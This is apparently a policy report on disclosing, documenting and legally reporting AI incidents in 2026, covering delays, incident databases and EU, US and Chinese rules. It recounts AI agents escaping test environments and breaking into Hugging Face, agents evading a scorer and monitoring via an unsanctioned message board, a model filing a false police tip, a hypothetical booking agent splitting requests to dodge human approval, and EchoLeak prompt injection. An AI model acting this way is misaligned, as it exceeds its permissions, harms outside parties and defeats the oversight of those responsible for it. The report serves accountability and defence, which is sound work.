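| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 Jun | – | – | 24 Sep | 98 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 Jul | By 13 Jul (Hugging Face), 19 Jul (OpenAI) | 20 Jul | 16 Jul (Hugging Face), 21 Jul (OpenAI) | 13, to OpenAI's notice |
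| Anthropic, false tip on a Philadelphia police site | 18 Jul | – | – | 9 Oct | 83 |
| AISI's hacking tests | 25–28 Jul | By 5 Aug | Before publication | By 5 Aug | Up to 11 |
| Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | From 20 Oct | During the test, by Epoch | Epoch noticed by itself | 13 Nov | 24 |
| Anthropic, three organisations | – | After 21 Jul | By 30 Jul | 30 Jul | – |
| Meta, one company | – | – | – | 5 Aug | – |

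In the Philadelphia case, a small one, Anthropic had a Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model filled in a form on one of them, claiming to know something about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, so nobody forwarded it to the police.

The three fastest disclosures followed events that somebody noticed during the test or soon after it. The four slow ones took between 83 and about 140 days, and the table has no public detection date for any of them. Without those dates, we can't tell whether a company failed to notice the event and needs better monitoring, or noticed it, kept quiet and needs a better reason to report.

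Manifold Security, an AI security company, has published a larger count. As of 30 October, its ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the incidents, or about 14, came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

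The seven delays that can be calculated from the table have a median of 83 days, which is reasonably close to Manifold's figure given how small and unsystematic the sample is. The result depends on which date is counted as the start of an incident. If the Hugging Face case started on 26 May, when agents first wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository, OpenAI took 56 days to disclose it rather than 13, though the company has no evidence that this event is connected to the later one.

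Manifold's low share for models also fits the companies' own reports. OpenAI wrote more about its incident than almost any other developer has, but it refers to the main model only as an internal research model, and it removed details of the model's training from the investigators' report. The 24% is harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as a full root cause. For example, Irregular explained the matching name and the open connection, but The Blaze points out that Irregular never gave the total number of real systems attacked.

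The ledger probably also understates the delay. It can only include disclosed incidents, so a September incident that took four months to come out would have been missing on 30 October. Incidents that companies never disclose have no delay to count. Manifold works in AI security, so it has some interest in making disclosure look poor.

### Which changes are in place?

Companies announced many changes after these incidents, but an announced change may not be finished. OpenAI's technical report blurs the difference by listing tools still in development under the heading "Changes made".

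| Change | Stage | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training and running the main model behind the attack | In place since 25 July, by OpenAI's account | Outside the METR and Redwood investigation |
| OpenAI removes the package store from the research environment and requires stronger isolation | In place, by OpenAI's account | Outside the METR and Redwood investigation |
| OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning and actions automatically | Partly in place, with the goal of covering every model that uses tools | METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents |
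| OpenAI builds tools for halting tests across the company and rules for escalating misaligned behaviour | In development in August | None known |
| OpenAI notifies affected third parties | Under way in September, with dozens told | None known |
| OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | None known |
| Anthropic changes its training after the false police tip | Announced 9 October | None known |
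| Developers take in embedded evaluators and external auditors | Pledged in September | Would itself provide a check |
| Trajectory Labs suspends its safety tests | In place since 2 November | None known |
| Evaluators follow Epoch's three standards | Proposed in November | None known |

Even the changes already made needed checking. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the family of models behind the attack had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down.

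The new monitoring is the most promising item. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI already understood this case when it improved the system, and a monitor usually does better on a known attack than on a new one. METR's test is more informative, and thezvi sums it up in *AI #192* as "More work left to do".

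An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test run. Under the new rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required staff to pause the test even though they thought the activity was harmless. This change might have helped more in June than any improvement in detection.

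OpenAI's September scheme for notifying third parties starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. The company also publishes anonymised summaries of what the models did. This should warn many people who would never have found the events themselves, but OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria. thezvi also criticises OpenAI for leaving the targets to decide whether to name themselves.

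Evaluators embedded in a company could check such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and six companies promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship, in which evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The METR and Redwood investigation had some of these problems even though OpenAI cooperated.

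The later escapes do not show that all these changes failed. OpenAI's escape in September shows that its protections still had at least one gap, but OpenAI has not published how many runs took place before and after the changes, so we can't tell whether escapes had become rarer. AISI's agents got out before anyone had published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. The Trajectory case is more worrying because evaluators had had nearly two months to read OpenAI's report. This suggests that lessons from a large developer do not reliably reach a small one. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that stronger controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

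The dates show no clear trend either. Most of the incidents reported in September and October had happened between May and July, when few of the changes were in place. This could mean that the changes are working, or that many later incidents aren't public yet. If 70 days is a typical delay between an incident and its disclosure, half of the incidents from mid-October would still not be public in late December.

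## What must a report on an AI failure record?

Few of the incidents in Manifold's ledger were reported with the exact model and version, so outsiders could rarely have tried to reproduce the failure. A company can disclose an incident promptly and still leave out the details others need to find the same fault in their own systems.

Suppose the hotel-booking agent has gone into use at a travel company, and a newspaper prints this:

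> An AI booking assistant cancelled the rooms of 14 guests at a seaside hotel. The guests found out when they arrived on Saturday. The travel company that runs the assistant has apologised, paid for other rooms and said it has fixed the problem.

An engineer at another travel company learns from this that such a failure can happen, but she can't tell whether her own agent would fail the same way or what to change if it would.

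### Four differences from an ordinary bug

Repeating the same steps reproduces most software bugs, but it may not reproduce an AI failure, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent cancels other guests' bookings in 3% of runs, an engineer who repeats the request five times has an 86% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A report must therefore give the number of attempts and failures, along with the exact input, model version and settings.

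The cause may also lie in training, in which case nobody can identify it from one conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. For such cases, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for every version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding code.

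A failure in one company's model may recur in another's, because developers use similar data and methods. An inventory of components can show which ordinary programs share a flawed component, but it can't show which models share a harmful tendency. A report should therefore include a test that other developers can run on their own models.

A flaw in a model may have no patch, so the correction often has to be made in the system around the model. A report that describes only the model's behaviour leaves out the parts of the system that are easiest to fix.

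### When a CVE number fits

A CVE number works well when people can name the product, the affected versions and a remedy. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met these conditions and received the number CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could use an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. A CVE number suited EchoLeak even though it involved a language model, because Microsoft could change the software that controls what the model reads and what it may send out.

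In the travel company's case, a CVE number would suit a fault in a commercial booking program that let any account cancel any booking, but not the model's tendency to mistake similar bookings for duplicates. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) discusses an earlier example, a weakness in many machine-learning classifiers that CERT/CC had recorded under one of its own numbers. A CVE number would not have helped anyone notify the vendors, because researchers had known about the weakness for years and no list showed which products used the affected algorithms.

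People sometimes dispute whether a security flaw should get a CVE number. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a model provider with the authority to assign the numbers should decide, and that a reporter it turns down could appeal to the CVE programme. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) would instead create a parallel catalogue for model flaws, called Common Flaws and Exposures. A shared name would help people discuss a model's tendency, but somebody would have to decide when two models have the same tendency. With code, engineers can often settle this by finding the same faulty lines in both programs.

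### Tracing an agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use for human error, and sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are the same in every use of the agent, and include its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors vary from case to case, and include a vague request, a tool with excessive access or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term "cognitive error" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

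Applied to the cancelled rooms, the framework produces a list of suspects and the records needed to check each one:

| Kind of factor | Possible cause | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model update made the agent readier to treat similar bookings as duplicates | Change log, test runs on both versions |
| Contextual | The agent's account could reach every booking at the hotel | List of tools and permissions |
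| Cognitive (observation) | The agent overlooked the guests' names | Exact inputs, reasoning record, actions |
| Cognitive (understanding) | The agent processed the names but took matching dates to mean a duplicate | Exact inputs, reasoning record, actions |

Several of these can be true at once, and the groups overlap. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category helps them find a correction.

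Public information was not enough to complete the framework's analysis of EchoLeak. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognized the attacker's commands and followed them anyway. These errors could need different fixes, and the public advisories omitted the logs and reasoning records that might show which one occurred. Even the reasoning records could mislead investigators, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its action.

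Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draw on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when somebody attacks an agent. They add several records to the earlier framework:

- everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it, since an attacker may have planted false information there long before;
- how much the agent could do without approval by design, and how much it did during the incident;
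- the chain of people and agents that passed on the task, and whose identity the agent used for each action;
- the messages between agents, and which agents took part.

The last item matters because components can each work as intended and still fail in combination. The list is meant for attacks on agents, but Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to describe cases like the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, in which the agents did the harm.

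Their list includes authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. A report that printed a valid token would let its readers into the system, so naming the account should usually be enough. They call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be compulsory.

### One flaw, several developers

So far the report has concerned an event. Suppose the engineer at the second travel company tests her own agent, which runs on another developer's model, and sees the same behaviour on a practice copy. Nobody has lost a room, but she has found a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy, even an implicit one, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The flaw need not have harmed anyone.

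Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may have trouble finding out where to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default. A person who finds a flaw in several companies' models therefore has to report it to each company separately.

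Longpre and colleagues responded by building a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts reports of flaws, hazards and incidents on one form. The first answers determine which later questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form is a compromise between reporters, who wanted it short, and recipients, who wanted detail. Developers said they needed the version, the location and how the user had reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product, whereas most existing forms collect only the model's name.

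A single submission should save reporters a lot of work. But it doesn't oblige any developer to act, and a developer may decide the behaviour breaks none of its policies. It also gives more people details of a flaw that may have no fix, much as the EU's shared reporting website does.

### The cancelled rooms as a usable report

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that asks reporters to mark uncertain entries as known, estimated or unknown, and to describe what the system did separately from why. A report on the cancelled rooms along those lines, with some of the agent records added, might look like this:

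| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit broken | The agent may change only its own customer's bookings. It cancelled 14 other guests' bookings. | Known |
| Dates | Cancelled 5 May, noticed 9 May, access withdrawn 9 May | Known |
| Consequence | 14 guests without rooms, about €2,900 in costs | Costs estimated |
| Model | Exact name, version of 28 April, default settings, reached through the developer's programming interface | Known |
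| Request | A customer asked the agent to cancel his duplicate booking | Known |
| Access | By design, one customer's bookings. In practice, every booking at the hotel, through a shared company account | Known |
| Approval | Staff approve any request to cancel more than three bookings. The agent sent 15 single requests, so staff saw none of them | Known |
| Reasoning record | Treats bookings with the same dates and room type as duplicates | Known, but may not reflect the real process |
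| Repeat runs on a copy | Same failure in 6 of 200 runs, in 0 of 200 with the previous version, and in 5 of 200 with another developer's model | Known |
| Other hotels affected | Logs since 28 April not yet searched | Unknown |
| Evidence | Full logs and settings kept for investigators | Known |

Nobody could fill this in on the first day, so Sidhu and colleagues link an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number.

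Another company that read only the newspaper story could decide to be more careful with booking agents, but it could do little else. The report supports much more specific corrections. The travel company can give the agent an account that reaches only one customer's bookings, which would protect other guests whatever the model does. It can also count cancellations per customer request, so that splitting them up no longer avoids the need for approval.

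The repeat runs also point to the model. If both versions were equally likely to fail, a split as uneven as six to none would occur only about 3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to return to the previous version while the developer examines the update. Switching to the other developer's model would probably not help, and that developer should be warned.

The company can also use the report to check whether a correction to the model worked. If the failure rate were still 3%, the chance of 200 runs without a failure would be about 0.2%. The testers should count attempted cancellations as well as successful ones, because the new account would block cancellations without changing the model's tendency to attempt them.

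### Sorting by cause, harm or stage

A collection of reports is more useful when people can group similar ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe two main families of classification. The first includes the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, which records a system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. It also includes the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal scheme, which records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The second family sorts by harm. It includes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which separates tangible from intangible harm, and MIT's scheme of seven risk domains.

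An event's stage can mean when in the system's life it happened, as in MIT's causal scheme, or how far it progressed towards harm, as in Wei and Heim's sequence from hazard to harm event.

| Sorted by | The cancelled rooms | Mainly helps to |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unintentional action by an AI, excessive access | Choose a correction |
| Harm | Tangible, financial loss | Decide which incidents deserve most attention |
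| Stage | Harm event, after release | See which safeguards failed to stop it |

A database can use all three, because each provides different information. Sorting by harm alone can hide differences that matter for repairs. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after it misidentified a stop sign. Both could appear as collisions with physical injuries, although they need different fixes.

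Causes are harder to label consistently than attacker involvement because there are more answers to choose from. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) compared two sets of labels for 72 agent incidents. The two sets agreed in 66 cases on whether an attacker was involved and in 55 on the root cause. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was nearly the same for both, at 0.68 and 0.70. One author also checked 30 incidents and agreed with every final label, but agreeing with an existing label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

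When a source named several causes, the labels recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. For the cancelled rooms, that would probably be the confusion about duplicates. Anyone who read only the label would retrain the model and leave the shared account in place.

### What public databases can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database links submitted reports, mostly news stories, to the incidents they describe. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. In one of these incidents, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 workers were treated and another said 24 were sent to hospital, so readers could mistake the two stories for separate accidents if an editor hadn't linked them. The OECD's monitor also groups news stories into incidents and hazards.

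Both are useful for establishing that a kind of failure has happened and for finding earlier cases similar to a new one. They are much less useful for identifying causes, because journalists seldom have the logs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that neither they nor two other public collections require details of how an agent came to act. It proposes a registry that makes these fields compulsory and marks them as missing when the sources don't support an entry, which would at least make the gaps visible.

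The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of danger. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that it depends on how much a system is used, how much harm each use causes and how much of that harm people report. Suppose booking agents handle a million bookings one year and wrongly cancel 100, and the press covers 10 of those cancellations. The next year they handle four million and wrongly cancel 200, and the press covers 30. A database built from press reports would show three times as many incidents, although the risk per booking had halved.

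Entries also vary widely in how many events they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two conversations and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and three others described safety tests. These totals don't establish that the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year. Mengesha and colleagues treat such totals as lower bounds and look for other data on harm and use before judging a trend.

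AI incident databases also miss some kinds of incidents more than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says such databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. Harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

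These biases can change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of reports of an established type of failure could fall even as the failure became more common.

### Who should see the full report?

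The records that make a report useful can also cause harm. The travel company's logs contain guests' names and travel dates, its standing instructions to the agent may be a trade secret, and the test that triggers the failure in another developer's model could help someone cause it deliberately. Some evidence, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave reporters guidance about such evidence.

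Keeping fewer records reduces these risks but may make investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, the logs of the cancellations would already have been deleted if the hotel had complained six weeks later. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally keeps nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

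A reasonable compromise is to keep the full evidence and give different readers different parts of it. For the cancelled rooms, the public version could describe the broken limit, the consequence, the excessive access and the correction. The two model developers would also get the exact versions and the test. Only investigators would see the full logs, and they would see the guests' names only if they needed them. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) also recommends a de-identified channel so that engineers can give details without fear of repercussions.

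Removing names may not be enough to hide a company's identity. If a report says that an agent cancelled 14 rooms at a seaside hotel in May, anyone who read about it in the newspaper will know which company was involved. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore favour standard categories over narrative in widely shared reports, with each category broad enough to cover many cases. This protects companies, but an engineer learns less from the category "excessive access" than from the story of the 15 single requests.

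Publishing only totals can also expose confidential information, because someone can submit false reports to work out what the real ones contain. Suppose an authority publishes the total for a category once that category has five reports. A rival could file four false reports and, if the total then appeared, would know that at least one real incident had been reported. The authority would need to check who submitted each report before counting it.

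Graded access also leaves the public dependent on the few people who can see the full records. Regulators may lack the expertise to analyse an agent's logs, and a company's own investigators have reasons to prefer an explanation that suits the company. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries of trends. For serious incidents, giving a second, independent team the full records would also help, since readers of the public version can't tell whether the first team chose the right cause.

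## Who must report AI incidents, to whom and how fast?

Governments in Europe, the United States and China require companies to report some AI incidents. Most of these duties apply only after serious harm, so they probably didn't cover most of the agent break-ins of summer 2026. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The laws deal mainly with incident reporting, although information sharing can also warn other developers.

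### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

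| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority |
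| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents as in Article 73; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, otherwise as in Article 73 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
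| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (since November 2025) | Network operators | Harm to networks, systems or data above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial internet regulator |
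| China, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | The competent authority |

The rules also differ on near misses, on testing inside a company, and on whether anyone else learns from the report:

| Rule | Near misses | Internal testing | Sharing of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | Only tests in real-world conditions | Providers must investigate, but need not tell other companies |
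| Article 55 and the Code | Only as background to a serious incident | The Code covers a model's whole life cycle, but models that never reach the market are a doubtful case | Developers need not tell one another |
| SB 53 | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes, except deception in tests meant to elicit it | Developers need not; the state must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027 |
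| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Developers need not tell one another |
| China, cybersecurity | No | Only if the event harms a network, system or data | Operators must send lessons to the authority within 30 days of resolving the incident |
| China, generative AI | No | No | No |

California's term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the law:

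- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

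Only the last of these can occur without harm. New York legislators first tied reports to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but later adopted California's definition. The two states now define reportable incidents the same way but set different deadlines for reporting them. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. If every state chose its own deadline and office, a developer might have to report the same facts several times during the week when its engineers were still trying to stop the agents.

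Unlike the other rules, China's cybersecurity measures require whoever runs the affected network to report, so the victim of a break-in must report it even if another company's AI agents were responsible. Victims may well notice first, as Hugging Face did, but they often can't tell whether an AI agent was involved.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

The European and American deadlines for frontier developers start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred. They do not limit the time before that, which can be most of the delay. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that the false tip Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic would therefore have discovered it around 28 September, and it published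 its account 11 days later.

That is within California's 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on about 1 October, eight days before publication and 75 days after the event. Neither law would have required a notice, however, because the tip harmed nobody. A short deadline could discourage a company from searching its old records, because each discovery would start another reporting period. To shorten the 72 days between the event and its discovery, a law would have to require companies to monitor their logs or search them regularly.

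### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July 2026. If the event was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, an initial report was due by 25 July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities. This doesn't show that Article 55 required the notice, since a cautious company might send one to avoid a later dispute. Article 73 did not yet apply, and a hacking test is unlikely to count as a high-risk system anyway.

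California would have required a report by 4 August if the incident had qualified, but state officials said it did not reach the threshold. The law's wording supports them for the kinds of event that are reportable only if they cause harm. Nobody died or was hurt, and the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

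The clause on deception is harder to apply. The agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and they broke into Hugging Face partly because they believed the scorer would catch them cheating. Officials would have to decide whether this amounts to deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring, whether a test of hacking ability was "designed to elicit" such behaviour, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about all three.

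From January 2027, New York's law would probably not require anyone to report such an event either, because it uses the same definition as California's. Its shorter deadline would therefore make no difference.

The same break-in could thus require a report in the EU but not in California. The warnings that OpenAI's staff had in June and early July, which might have prevented the break-in, appear to fall outside every rule in the tables because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

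### Seven changes to the laws

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends seven changes to the European and American state rules. The table pairs each change with a problem from the 2026 cases.

| Recommendation | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach outside addresses on 6 July, two days before they got out |
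| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Many of the break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research left out the causes in training and the adequacy of the repairs |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | Transluce could not confidently say whose agents had tried to hack Canada's national archive |
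| Specify which data developers must keep | Routine deletion can destroy logs before anyone asks for them |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company that reports may be supplying evidence against itself |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task about two months after OpenAI had described the danger |

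Including near misses and internal testing would add the most reports. With both changes, OpenAI might have had to tell an authority about the message board in June. An official could then have asked why the test was still running, although nobody knows whether OpenAI would have stopped it. The seventh recommendation would be useful even if the thresholds stayed the same, because authorities currently have no duty to turn one developer's report into advice for the others.

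### Reasons to keep the duty narrow

Reporting takes staff time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. If one run in 1,000 had contained a blocked attempt to escape the test environment, a duty to report each near miss would have required 141 reports. At ten hours each, they would take one person almost nine months. Anthropic could spare the staff, but a small evaluator such as Trajectory Labs might respond by running fewer safety tests.

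Companies may also report too much. If a company can be fined for leaving out an event but not for sending a trivial one, its lawyers will probably advise it to send everything. The authority then has the same problem as the hospital managers who left minor reports unattended, and it may overlook a report about agents taking over an internal system among many about failed web requests. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff must check every alert from automated monitors, so more sensitive monitors create more work.

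Legislators might also define "incident" in law too early, and a poor definition would be slow to correct. Sidhu and colleagues list questions that researchers haven't settled, such as when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face case could count as one incident, as two if the attack on OpenAI's own systems is counted separately, or as roughly 700 if each agent that took part is counted.

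But waiting also has a drawback, because governments are already writing different definitions into law. Sidhu and colleagues think that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions create friction and someone will eventually have to reconcile them.

The objections about burden and over-reporting apply mainly to a rule that requires a separate notice of each event within days. A law could instead require prompt notice when an agent reaches someone else's system or takes control of an internal one, and a quarterly summary of blocked attempts. The 141 reports would then become four summaries a year, perhaps with a few individual notices. This would not settle what counts as one event, but an authority could revise the instructions for a summary more easily than a legislature could amend a statute.

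### What US agencies advise

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that covers much of what the laws leave out. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices range from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting.

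The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator has set, whether or not the operator wrote those limits down. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

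By these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in is clearly a control incident, and the failed attempts of 6 July look like near misses. The hotel agent's stray request probably counts as an incident too, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised contact with outsiders and exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced, and the agent did both. A company could still argue that one rejected booking change was not "significant". The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work and tell companies to set their own scores, so two companies could classify the same request differently.

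An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was following commands an attacker hid in a web page, or if someone had secretly altered the model to misbehave. So EchoLeak, in which an attacker's email made Microsoft's Copilot reveal confidential data, would not be a control incident. The agencies are separating incidents that originate with the AI system from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its data is the target.

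The distinction makes sense for choosing a remedy, but it is hard to use when deciding whether to report, because a company often has to investigate before it knows whether an agent was following planted instructions. Companies would do better to report first and classify the event later. TechRadar's author objects to the exclusion because deployed agents face such attacks. He also complains that the guidance neglects the victims, none of whom were training or testing an agent. He works for a company that sells security services to potential victims, but his complaint is partly fair. The agencies do tell developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, including any that were not the final target, but they offer little advice on how a company like Hugging Face can protect itself.

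The agencies advise companies to keep whatever model weights, intermediate training versions, test environments and logs an investigation needs. A summary in the National Law Review adds that the evidence to keep includes actions the system rejected, which a company interested only in successful break-ins might throw away. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps with the analysis should come from a different family than the one under investigation. The METR and Redwood investigators could not fully meet this standard because they relied on a model that had powered some of the attacking agents.

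Before restarting, a company should rebuild its systems from verified versions, confirm that monitoring and shutdown tools work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior managers should also be satisfied with the remaining risk. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, a replay of the earlier incident might have revealed no problem, because the company had closed the earlier routes. Checking every permitted connection would have been more likely to find the route that was still open.

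The agencies also warn against retraining a model in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect. A model penalised whenever a monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor.

Companies should first meet their legal obligations, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. They should explain the agents' unsanctioned actions as well as which systems the agents compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that public disclosure should come "as early as feasible" where appropriate, which gives companies more leeway than a deadline set in days.

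Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts and insurers adopt them, ignoring them could be expensive even though no law requires them. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### A common form and a private scheme

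The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory for its users. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, so a national authority that wanted reports of near misses would have to add them. The framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline. Its value depends on whether governments base their own reporting forms on it.

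The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has also proposed a voluntary scheme, SAFE. An industry scheme can start before any law is passed, but it binds only the organisations that join, and developers have less reason to join the more they have to hide. The US agencies' guidance has the same weakness.

Sharing information across borders is even harder. The World Internet Conference lists the exchange of risk information between countries among the most evident gaps its survey found, along with incident reporting and post-incident reviews.

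### The White House works on a process

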